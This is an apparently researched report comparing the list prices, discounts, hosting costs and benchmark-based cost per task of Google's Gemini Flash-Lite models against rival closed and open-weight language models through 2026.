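Grok 4.1 Fast was the only one of the three rivals in Google's launch table that was cheaper than 3.1 Flash-Lite, and xAI withdrew it ten weeks later. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests to it and several other retired models were redirected to Grok 4.3. Programs could therefore keep running without code changes while their costs went up. The input price rose from $0.20 to $1.25, using the Grok 4.3 figure from Mem0, a company that makes memory software for AI agents. Input alone for the example workload would cost $10,000 a month on Grok 4.3, compared with a total of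 $1,850 on Grok 4.1 Fast.

xAI has not released another model at the old price. Its API page, now under the name SpaceXSI, lists Grok 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5 as its latest models for text, and prices Grok 4.7 at $2.00/$6.00. Mem0's price guide, updated after Grok 4.7 came out in September, also includes some cheaper models. The cheapest is Grok Build 0.1 at $1.00/$2.00, which brings the example bill to $9,000, nearly five times what it was on Grok 4.1 Fast.

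In the first half of 2026, Google raised the price of its cheapest models, OpenAI's new small models also became more expensive, and xAI removed its cheap model. After July, OpenAI and then Anthropic made deep price cuts, while Google left both of its Gemini 3 Flash-Lite models at their launch prices.

### Discounts and surcharges

The table covers models available in autumn 2026 and compares each company's discounts for batch processing and repeated text, and its surcharges for long prompts.

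| Model | Batch discount | Cached input, per million tokens | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | $0.025, plus hourly storage | No surcharge |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | $0.01, after a first write at $0.125 | $0.20/$0.75 above 272,000 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50% | From $0.01 | $0.50/$2.50 above 100,000 tokens |
| Grok 4.7 | 20% to 50% | $0.50 | $4.00/$12.00 from 200,000 tokens |

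Batch processing makes little difference to the ranking because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all halve their prices for it. The range for xAI comes from an unofficial summary by Token Plan. Like Google, OpenAI has a half-price Flex tier and a more expensive tier for faster service, which OpenAI calls Fast mode. Fast mode on GPT-6 Luna costs $0.20/$1.00, which OpenAI says is twice the normal price. At that rate, the example workload would cost $2,100 a month, less than on Google's Standard tier for 3.1 Flash-Lite.

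OpenAI charges 25% extra when it first caches text, then a tenth of the input price each time the model reuses it, with no hourly storage fee like Google's. It keeps the text for at least 30 minutes. If a developer sends 100 questions in an hour about a 100,000-token product manual, the manual costs about 35 cents on 3.1 Flash-Lite, including 10 cents for storage. On GPT-6 Luna it costs 11 cents, or slightly more if OpenAI has to store it twice. On Haiku 5.5 the manual and a question together would exceed 100,000 tokens, so Anthropic would bill each request at the higher rate.

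Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares best with Haiku on long prompts. Summarising a 200,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs about 5 cents on Flash-Lite and 10 cents on Haiku 5.5. GPT-6 Luna costs 2 cents for the same task, and it remains cheaper than Flash-Lite even with its surcharge for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

In March, xAI charged double its usual Grok 4.1 Fast price for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, and $0.05 for cached input, according to LLM Gateway's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*. The 200,000-token summary would have cost about 8 cents on Grok, more than on 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google could therefore have been cheaper, despite its higher list price, for a developer who mainly worked with long documents or heavily reused the same instructions.

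### Audio, context length and free use

Unlike the Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4 Fast accept only text and images, so developers have to pay for transcription before they can process recordings with them. OpenAI's cheaper transcription models cost $0.003 to $0.0045 a minute, or 18 to 27 cents an hour. xAI charges 10 cents an hour for recorded speech. On 3.1 Flash-Lite, an hour of audio costs about 6 cents to send and the transcript another 1.6 cents, if the model uses no thinking tokens. For a company that processes call recordings, this saving could outweigh Flash-Lite's higher text prices.

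Google has lost most of its advantage over OpenAI in context length. In March, GPT-5 mini and nano had context windows of 400,000 tokens, well under half the size of 3.1 Flash-Lite's. GPT-5.6 Luna has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Grok 4 Fast had the largest window, at two million tokens, but xAI retired it along with Grok 4.1 Fast.

OpenAI had no equivalent of Google's free tier in October, according to CostBench, although it does provide a free moderation model. That model checks content against OpenAI's own categories of harm, so a marketplace could use it to screen listings for threats or sexual content, but not to apply its own rules, such as those on counterfeit goods.

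OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web search calls, plus the cost of the tokens the searches return. On GPT-6 Luna, 10,000 tokens of results per call add $1 per 1,000 calls, for a total of $11. Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries after its free allowance, so it is cheaper for light use and more expensive for heavy use. Both companies charge 10% extra to process data in a chosen region, though OpenAI does so only for models released since 5 March 2026.

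### The ranking in December 2026

The next table ranks Google's small models against the cheapest models from the other three companies, using the latest available list prices. The bills again exclude thinking tokens.

| Model | List price (input/output) | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (listed in October) | $0.05/$0.40 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10/$0.40 | $1,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $1,050 |
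| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10/$0.50 | $1,050 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25/$1.50 | $2,750 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30/$2.50 | $3,650 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (introductory price) | $0.75/$3.75 | $7,875 |
| Grok Build 0.1 | $1.00/$2.00 | $9,000 |

Among the four companies' newest low-cost models, Google's is the third cheapest, as it was in March. OpenAI's and xAI's were cheaper then, and Anthropic's was far more expensive. Now xAI's is the most expensive, and Google's 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about three and a half times as much as the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

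The example workload still costs $50 less on Google's older 2.5 Flash-Lite, released in June 2025, than on GPT-6 Luna or Haiku 5.5. It costs even less on Gemini Decision 1, at $800, but that model returns only probabilities and scores. Franzen's price table also includes a "Contributor" rate of $0.10/$0.20 for two of Meta's Muse Spark models, which normally cost $1.25/$4.25. The workload would cost $900 at that rate.

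A marketplace that moved from 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-6 Luna would save $1,700 a month at list prices, or about 62% of its bill, if both models used the same number of tokens. The saving would disappear if Luna generated 340 more output tokens per request than Flash-Lite, including thinking tokens.

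## Prices of open-weight models

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also competes with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Several of them cost much less for the same bulk work. At prices on 1 December 2026, the example workload of 10 million listing checks would have cost $315 a month on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the cheapest provider, compared with $2,750 on Flash-Lite.

Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it by the token. These companies, known as hosts, didn't pay to train the model, so their main costs are chips, electricity and staff. They sell much the same product, and customers can often switch hosts by editing a line or two of code, so a host that charges far more than its running costs risks losing customers to a cheaper one. The model's developer may also sell access, but it has to compete with these hosts, whereas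 Google alone sets the price of Flash-Lite.

Prices for gpt-oss-120b have fallen close to the cost of running it. On 1 December, OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to hosts, listed 19 hosts for the model. The lowest price was $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, which averages 4.3 cents per million tokens for traffic with eight input tokens per output token. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested the same mix in *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* and put the hardware cost at 3.6 to 5.5 cents, depending on the rent for the chip. On Nvidia's newer B200, the cost is 1.1 cents, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*. At the lowest price, a host with fully occupied H100s roughly breaks even, while one with B200s can still make a profit.

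### DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Gemma

The table shows what the example workload costs without thinking tokens on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and on open-weight models from OpenAI and Google.

| Model and seller | Date of price | List price (input/output) | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat model, from DeepSeek | March 2026 | $0.28/$0.42 | $2,450 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from DeepSeek | Before September 2026 | $0.14/$0.28 | $1,260 |
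| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from DeepSeek, off-peak | 8 September 2026 | $0.22/$0.66 | $2,090 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek, off-peak | 30 November 2026 | $0.15/$0.60 | $1,500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek, peak | 30 November 2026 | $0.30/$1.20 | $3,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B, from 15 hosts | 18 November 2026 | $0.04/$0.15 to $0.15/$0.60 | $395 to $1,500 |
| gpt-oss-120b, from 19 hosts | 1 December 2026 | $0.03/$0.15 to $0.35/$0.75 | $315 to $3,175 |

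When Google launched 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cost not much more than DeepSeek for work that is mostly input. The price tracker *LLM API 公開価格* recorded DeepSeek's official rate on 21 March as $0.28/$0.42, which makes the example workload only 11% cheaper than on Flash-Lite. DeepSeek charged more for input but much less for output, so a translation cost 60% less. DeepSeek had set that rate in September 2025, when it halved its input price and cut its output price by 75%, according to The Decoder.

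DeepSeek has since raised and then lowered its prices. V4 Flash, released in April, cost $0.14/$0.28 before the increase. By 8 September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed it at $0.22/$0.66 off-peak and double that at peak times (seven hours of the Beijing working day, Monday to Friday). Two days later, DeepSeek replaced it with V4.1 Flash at a lower price. DeepSeek's announcement (2026) attributed the reduction to a more efficient design, which uses 8 billion of the model's 552 billion parameters to read each input token and 16 billion to write each output token. The example workload still costs 19% more on V4.1 Flash off-peak than it did on V4 Flash at $0.14/$0.28.

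A marketplace that spreads its requests evenly through the week would send about a fifth of them at peak times and pay DeepSeek roughly $1,810 a month. If it sent them all at peak times, it would pay $3,000, slightly more than it would pay for Flash-Lite.

The other two models are smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B, released in April 2026, has about 25 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. The $315 bill for gpt-oss-120b is a minimum because the model always generates thinking tokens before it answers. With 300 thinking tokens per request, the bill at the cheapest host rises to $765, compared with $7,250 on 3.1 Flash-Lite.

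### Why hosts charge different prices

Prices for the same model can differ tenfold between sellers. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, an entry in Merge's catalogue of models and hosts, listed nine sellers of DeepSeek's current model on 30 November. The prices below are off-peak for sellers whose prices vary by time of day.

| Host of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | List price (input/output) | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
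| Pareto | $0.105/$0.42 | $1,050 |
| DeepInfra (30% discount) | $0.14/$0.42 | $1,330 |
| Luminal | $0.135/$0.54 | $1,350 |
| DeepSeek, Particle AI | $0.15/$0.60 | $1,500 |
| Fireworks AI | $0.22/$0.66 | $2,090 |
| Baseten, Novita AI, Telnyx | $0.30/$1.20 | $3,000 |

DeepSeek's own price still seems to influence what other providers charge. A third of the standard offers that OpenRouter listed for the model on 1 December matched DeepSeek's peak rate of $0.30/$1.20.

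Some of the price spread comes from differences in speed. The most expensive host of gpt-oss-120b generated 1,114 tokens per second, and the slowest, one of the cheapest, generated 13. At those rates, a 50-token verdict takes about 0.05 seconds and four seconds, respectively. Some customers evidently value speed, since the fastest host handled 9% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter, but a marketplace that checks listings in bulk would gain little from it.

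Hosts can also charge less for slower service because they can wait for spare capacity. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the model at $0.09/$0.18 for immediate replies and $0.05/$0.09 for results within 24 hours. DeepSeek charged $0.22/$0.66 for the same version in early September.

But speed and reliability don't explain much of the spread in prices. One host offered gpt-oss-120b at $0.03/$0.17, with 124 tokens per second and no recorded downtime. Another charged $0.15/$0.60 for 82 tokens per second and was available only 95.5% of the time. Context length doesn't explain much either, because all nine hosts in Merge's catalogue accept a million tokens of context for V4.1 Flash. Telnyx, one of the most expensive, has the lowest output limit, at 64,000 tokens instead of 384,000. Buyers may stay with a more expensive host because they already have a contract with it or trust its security.

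Which host is cheapest also depends on how much of the input is repeated. The host with the lowest input price for V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter charged $0.051 per million new tokens and $0.018 per million cached tokens. Another charged $0.15 and $0.003. Because most traffic to the model was repeated text, customers paid less on average at the second host, $0.015 per million input tokens compared with $0.022 at the first. DeepSeek's own cached rate is also $0.003 off-peak, with no storage fee listed. At that rate, asking 100 questions about a 100,000-token product manual would cost about $0.045 for the manual, compared with $0.35 on 3.1 Flash-Lite.

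Some hosts save money through quantization, which stores the model's parameters in fewer bits, so there is less data to move and calculation is faster. In tests of a large Qwen model from Alibaba on Nvidia's B300 chip, SemiAnalysis found that a million tokens cost $0.14 at 4-bit precision and $0.34 at 8-bit precision. Together AI, itself a host, says the loss of quality at 4 bits is barely noticeable for some tasks if the host quantizes the model well.

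Lower precision can also make a model use more tokens. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the newsletter collectgarbage tested three hosts of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 30 hard maths problems. DeepInfra's output price for its 4-bit version was 32% below Z.AI's, but each solved problem cost 11% more. Parasail charged the same as Z.AI, but each solved problem cost 40% more. The 40% estimate is shaky because nearly all of the extra cost came from two answers that ran to the token limit without reaching a result. An earlier trial on easy problems found that answers were not typically longer, which suggests that short listing checks would be affected less.

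The newsletter found a smaller effect with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained for 4-bit use. DeepInfra's discount was 36% on the listed price and 33% per solved problem. OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so companies hosting that model have less to gain from reducing precision further.

### Renting hardware instead

A developer can also rent chips and run an open-weight model without a host. The cost per token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens served in that hour. SemiAnalysis measured 8,973 tokens per second on one H100 running gpt-oss-120b, counting input and output together, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. That comes to 32.3 million tokens an hour. At a retail rent of $1.78 an hour, a fully occupied chip costs 5.5 cents per million tokens.

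The test used 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. For that mix, 3.1 Flash-Lite costs an average of (8 × $0.25 + $1.50) ÷ 9, or 39 cents per million tokens. The rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so its cost per token doubles when it processes half as many tokens.

The $1.78 rent comes from SemiAnalysis's cost model, and a small customer may pay much more. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) put the rent for four to eight H100s at $15,000 to $40,000 a month. At $15,000 for four chips, each costs about $5.14 an hour.

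| Share of the chip's capacity in use | Cost per million tokens at $1.78 an hour | Cost per million tokens at $5.14 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| 50% | $0.11 | $0.32 |
| 25% | $0.22 | $0.64 |
| 10% | $0.55 | $1.59 |
| Break-even with Flash-Lite's $0.39 | 14% in use | 41% in use |

The example workload has 8.5 billion tokens a month. If an H100 handles these shorter requests at the same rate, it needs about 263 hours, or 36% of the month. Renting one chip for the full month would cost $1,300 at the lower rent and $3,750 at the higher, compared with $2,750 for Flash-Lite. For this workload, renting is cheaper than Flash-Lite below about $3.77 an hour, not counting staff or a spare chip for busy periods and breakdowns.

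Real traffic can raise the cost of renting. Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* found, in about a hundred test runs, that underused H100s cost 2.5 to 24 times as much per token at 1 to 10 requests per second. The example workload averages 3.8 requests per second, within that range. At the $1.78 rent, renting would cost more than Flash-Lite if underuse multiplied the cost per token by more than about seven.

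Renting a GPU to run an open-weight model is rarely cheaper than buying the model from a host, even when it is cheaper than Flash-Lite. The marketplace could save about $1,450 a month by renting one H100 at $1.78 an hour, but it would save $2,435 by buying the same model from the cheapest host, with no hardware to manage. Vercel points out that a developer who wants an open-weight model should compare the rent with a host's price for that model, not with the price of a closed model. At $1.78 an hour, running gpt-oss-120b on an H100 costs more than the lowest hosted price, even when the GPU is fully occupied.

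Larger models need more hardware. V4.1 Flash's 552 billion parameters take up about 276 gigabytes at four bits each, so holding them requires at least four 80-gigabyte H100s. Few companies that spend a few thousand dollars on Flash-Lite would have enough traffic to keep four H100s busy.

### What buyers give up and gain

Flash-Lite accepts more kinds of input than these models. Gemma 4 26B takes text, images and up to a minute of video, sampled at one frame per second, but no audio. V4.1 Flash takes text and images, and gpt-oss-120b takes only text. Flash-Lite's context window of about a million tokens is the same size as V4.1 Flash's, four times the size of Gemma's and eight times the size of gpt-oss-120b's.

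Having several hosts gives buyers more choice over where their data goes, but a given region may have few hosts or none. OpenRouter's business customers can keep gpt-oss-120b requests in Europe, where Amazon is the only host, at $0.15/$0.60. The example workload would cost $1,500 a month there, nearly five times the lowest price elsewhere but about half the $3,025 Google charges for Flash-Lite on a regional endpoint. OpenRouter had no European option for Gemma or V4.1 Flash.

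Chinese services also raise concerns about data protection and state censorship, which heise online mentioned in its report on the 2025 price cut. A company that can't send customers' messages to DeepSeek could buy V4.1 Flash from an American host such as Fireworks AI, at $0.22/$0.66. The host would then handle the data, but any political bias the model acquired in training would remain.

Open weights also let buyers keep using a model after its developer retires or replaces it. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on 10 September and rerouted requests for it to V4.1 Flash. The change lowered the price, but developers who had tested their programs on the old model were now using a different one. Other hosts can keep selling a retired model because they have their own copies. In August, several still offered the April version of V4 Flash on OpenRouter at $0.14/$0.28 or less, although DeepSeek had released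 a newer version on 31 July. Flash-Lite customers will not have that option once Google withdraws the model, which could happen as early as May 2027.

DeepSeek had also planned to reroute requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash from 14 September (TechNode, 2026), which would have ended access to V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. It dropped the plan before that date, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

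### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated in June 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach the same level. The calculation used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

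*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

These estimates compare the strongest models, so they are of little use for judging the cheapest. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 55.0%, gpt-oss-120b 5.8% and Gemma 4 26B 3.6%, all with reasoning on. At $0.03/$0.15, gpt-oss-120b is cheaper than V4.1 Flash at $0.15/$0.60, but it is also much less capable.

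For simple jobs, the difference in capability may not matter. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes very large savings once a freely licensed model can do a task. A marketplace doesn't need an open-weight model to score well on harder work if the model makes about as many mistakes as Flash-Lite on the marketplace's own listings.

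### Google as publisher and host

Google publishes one of Flash-Lite's cheaper competitors, Gemma 4 26B. It released the model a month after 3.1 Flash-Lite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies run the model and charge for it without paying Google. Amazon offers it, according to AWS's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B*. On OpenRouter, the host with the largest share of Gemma's tokens charged $0.09/$0.28. At that price, the example workload would cost $860 a month, less than a third of its cost on Flash-Lite.

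Google Cloud also sells open-weight models, including competitors' models, and its *Agent Platform Pricing* refers customers to a separate price list for them. The price directory LLM Reference lists Gemma 4 26B on Google Cloud at $0.15/$0.60, equal to the highest price on OpenRouter. It lists OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b on Google Cloud at $0.09/$0.36, so Google charges less for OpenAI's model than for its own.

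A marketplace could therefore switch from Flash-Lite to an open-weight model and stay on Google Cloud. Its monthly bill would fall from $2,750 to $1,500 with Gemma or $900 with gpt-oss-120b, excluding any thinking tokens. Google would lose part of the revenue, or all of it if the marketplace bought Gemma from Amazon instead.

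## What tests show a task costs

List prices are per token, not per finished task, so two models with the same list price can produce very different bills for the same job. They may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 do, and one may use many more thinking tokens before it answers. They also fail at different rates, and developers pay as much for a failed answer as for a good one.

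In tests of difficult work, the model with the lower list price often costs more to use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite uses few tokens in these tests but scores poorly. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scores higher but costs two to four times as much per task, a bigger increase than the rise in list price.

### Cost per completed task

The usual formula combines price, token use and reliability:

cost per completed task = (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens) ÷ success rate

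Output tokens include thinking tokens. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce a usable answer. Dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate gives the average cost of getting a usable answer. A model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, so each completed task costs 25% more than a single attempt. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a paper on reasoning settings, traces the measure to Erol and colleagues (2025), who called it cost-of-pass.

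*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model with a higher list price can be cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered the same question about lottery odds from the AIME, an American school maths competition.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| List price (input/output) | $1.75/$14.00 | $0.50/$3.00 |
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
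| Visible output tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

An output token costs less than a quarter as much on Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Flash generated twelve times as many, so its answer cost about 2.6 times as much. The question is short and adds almost nothing to either bill. Even if Gemini 3 Flash solved every problem like this one, GPT-5.2 would be cheaper per solved problem as long as it solved more than 39% of them.

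The formula assumes that the developer can spot a failed answer at no cost, and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The first assumption is reasonable for code that comes with automatic tests, but not for a marketplace's listing checks, where someone has to notice that a verdict is wrong. Suppose each mistake takes a minute of staff time at $18 an hour, or 30 cents. In the example workload of 10 million checks, one extra mistake per thousand listings would cost $3,000 a month, more than the $2,750 bill for 3.1 Flash-Lite. The marketplace would lose its $1,700 saving from switching to GPT-6 Luna if Luna made six more mistakes per 10,000 listings than Flash-Lite.

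Retries can also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. In *Razavi-Bench*, Zhang, Toomey and Jang (2026) put 50 questions about analogue circuits to 73 models, three times each. One question shows a component that looks like a familiar part but does a different job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the first model to score 90% overall, mistook it for the familiar part all three times. A developer who kept retrying that question would probably keep paying for wrong answers.

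### When the lower list price costs more

Chen and colleagues compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including competition maths, coding and factual questions. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. They put the share at 32% in a revised version in May, which used twelve sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more to run across all the tasks.

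Thinking tokens caused most of these reversals. When the researchers left them out of the bills in the first version, reversals fell by 70%. The revised version, which added tasks for AI agents, found that reversals also occur because one model may take ten times as many steps as another on the same query. The cost of a single request is also hard to predict, because the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same question again.

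One reversal involved two of Flash-Lite's original rivals, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini has a much lower list price, but the nine sets of tasks cost $53 on GPT-5 mini and $37 on Haiku. That comparison is probably too favourable to Haiku, which appears to have run without extended thinking. The totals also include wrong answers, so they are not costs per completed task. The researchers set the models to use their full reasoning ability, and a developer who turns thinking down should see fewer reversals. They did not test 3.1 Flash-Lite.

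Long thinking may be mostly waste for the simple jobs that Google recommends for Flash-Lite. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in the median test run with reasoning on, thinking made up 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. It concluded that this is inefficient for retrieval, routing, formatting and short answers.

Developers can also pay for thinking they didn't choose. According to *The Price of Thinking*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort. The paper tested different settings on 30 maths problems, with five calls per problem at each setting, and detected no difference in accuracy, although its data could not rule out a gain of up to 4.67 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal thinking, so developers who don't change the setting avoid most of this cost.

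Small models can use a lot of tokens for few correct answers when problems are too hard for them. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of reasoning efficiency, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 39,000 for the large one. Its price per token would have to be less than about a fourteenth of the large model's for its correct answers to be cheaper.

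On easier problems, a low list price is a better guide to what a task costs. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged about 720 tokens, and 83% to 84% were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged about 390 tokens, and 92% were correct. Flash's output price was 6.25 times Flash-Lite's, but each correct answer cost about three times as much, counting only the tokens in these answers.

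Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions. That could cancel out a modest price advantage. But at the cheapest host, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b charges a tenth as much per output token as 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it would have to use ten times as many for its output to cost the same. Nous Research also singled out the gpt-oss models for their very short reasoning.

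### Artificial Analysis's measurements

Artificial Analysis publishes the most detailed public measurements of Flash-Lite. It runs each model through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and reports the score and the tokens, time and money used. In June 2026 it began publishing a cost per task, which is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks, including tasks the model failed.

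When Google launched 3.1 Flash-Lite in March, it scored 34 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 22 for 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*. 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25 in July and 6 in November because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. An earlier revision lowered the best models' scores from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported.

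The July figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), and the November figures from its pages on 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Measurement | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Index score, July | 25 | 36 |
| Output tokens per task, July | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Cost per task, July | $0.04 | $0.09 |
| Time per task, July | 1.0 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
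| Index score, November | 6 | 12 |
| Output tokens for the whole index, November | 32.4 million | 43.8 million |
| Cost per task, November | $0.19 | $0.69 |
| Time per task, November | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Output speed, November | 317 tokens per second | 327 tokens per second |
| Delay before the answer starts, November | 8.1 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

The new model's higher prices explain only a small part of the doubling in July, though Artificial Analysis attributed it to them. At list prices, 20,000 output tokens on 3.1 Flash-Lite cost 3 cents, and 13,000 on 3.5 Flash-Lite cost 3.25 cents, so nearly all of the extra 5 cents must come from input. The input price rose by only 20%, so the newer model must have processed several times as much input per task. It probably takes more steps in the agent tests, where each step sends the accumulated text back to the model. The November figures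 also fit this explanation, since output for the whole index cost about 2.25 times as much on 3.5 Flash-Lite as on 3.1, while the total cost per task was 3.6 times as high.

A developer who uses Flash-Lite for single requests would not pay for those extra steps. With thinking turned off, 3.5 Flash-Lite costs only a third more than 3.1 Flash-Lite for the example workload.

3.1 Flash-Lite has a high output price for its price range but uses few tokens. The medians for that range are $0.80 per million output tokens and 97.1 million output tokens to complete the index. At those medians, the output would cost about $78, compared with $49 for 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, Flash-Lite scores 6, against a median of 21, and it may use fewer tokens partly because it stops early on tasks it can't do.

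For short replies, the delay before an answer matters more than output speed. At 317 tokens per second, 3.1 Flash-Lite generates a 50-token verdict in about 0.16 seconds, but in the November test it took 8.1 seconds to start answering. The delay also varies a lot. Artificial Analysis' Spanish-language page listed 3.2 seconds eleven days earlier, and The Decoder reported 5.1 seconds at launch. These figures are for the model with reasoning on, so a listing check with reasoning set to minimal should start sooner.

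In July, two open-weight models scored higher than 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 36. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 40 at its maximum reasoning setting, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 38. In August, after looking at Artificial Analysis's chart of score against cost per task, Willison thought a newer version of V4 Flash might offer the best value of any model. The chart accounts for token use, so his judgement reflects that as well as DeepSeek's low list price.

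### What the index leaves out

The tasks in the current index are much harder than most of Flash-Lite's work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, the model works on business projects that span several weeks, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. Others require it to change code in open-source projects, solve physics research problems or answer 3,000 factual questions.

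None of the nine tests consists of short classification, translation or data extraction. The closest is a set of questions about long professional PDFs, which counts for 5% of the score. The index is mostly in English and mostly text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately. A score of 6 is good evidence that 3.1 Flash-Lite should not run a long project unsupervised, but it is little evidence of whether the model can recognise a counterfeit handbag in a listing.

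The index's cost figures are also of limited use for short requests. An average index task costs $0.19 on 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly 700 times as much as one listing check with thinking turned off. For short requests, a trial run on each candidate model is a better guide to both cost and errors.

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) comes a little closer to such a comparison, although its questions are about biology research. In a pilot with 60 questions, 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 34 correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 36 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 39. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Flash-Lite had the highest list price of the three, but there was no sign that it answered more questions correctly as a result.

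### Google's own test results

Google reported in its launch post that 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 76.8% on MMMU Pro, a set of university-level questions about images. It also reported a rating of 1432 on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into a chess-style rating, so 1432 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

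Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the Gemini scores came from single attempts, with thinking set to high unless stated otherwise. Google's launch table listed those scores alongside the price per token, but a developer who wants the same accuracy has to pay for the thinking as well. For the competing models, Google ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from the models' developers or from Artificial Analysis, so the testing conditions may have differed. A copy of Artificial Analysis's results on Design for Online shows 3.1 Flash-Lite scoring 82.2% on GPQA Diamond, nearly five points below Google's figure.

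Google also reported, using figures from Artificial Analysis, that 3.1 Flash-Lite generated output 45% faster than 2.5 Flash and began its answers 2.5 times as fast. The Decoder described the new model as about as fast as 2.5 Flash-Lite, at more than 360 tokens per second, so developers already using that model would not see a similar gain in output speed.

In July Google DeepMind published a comparison of 3.5 Flash-Lite with 3.1 Flash-Lite and two competitors. The biggest improvements were in multi-step tasks.

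| Test | What the model does | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes problems in real software projects | 54.2% | 38.3% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completes coding tasks with typed commands | 54.0% | 31.0% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a computer | 74.0% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
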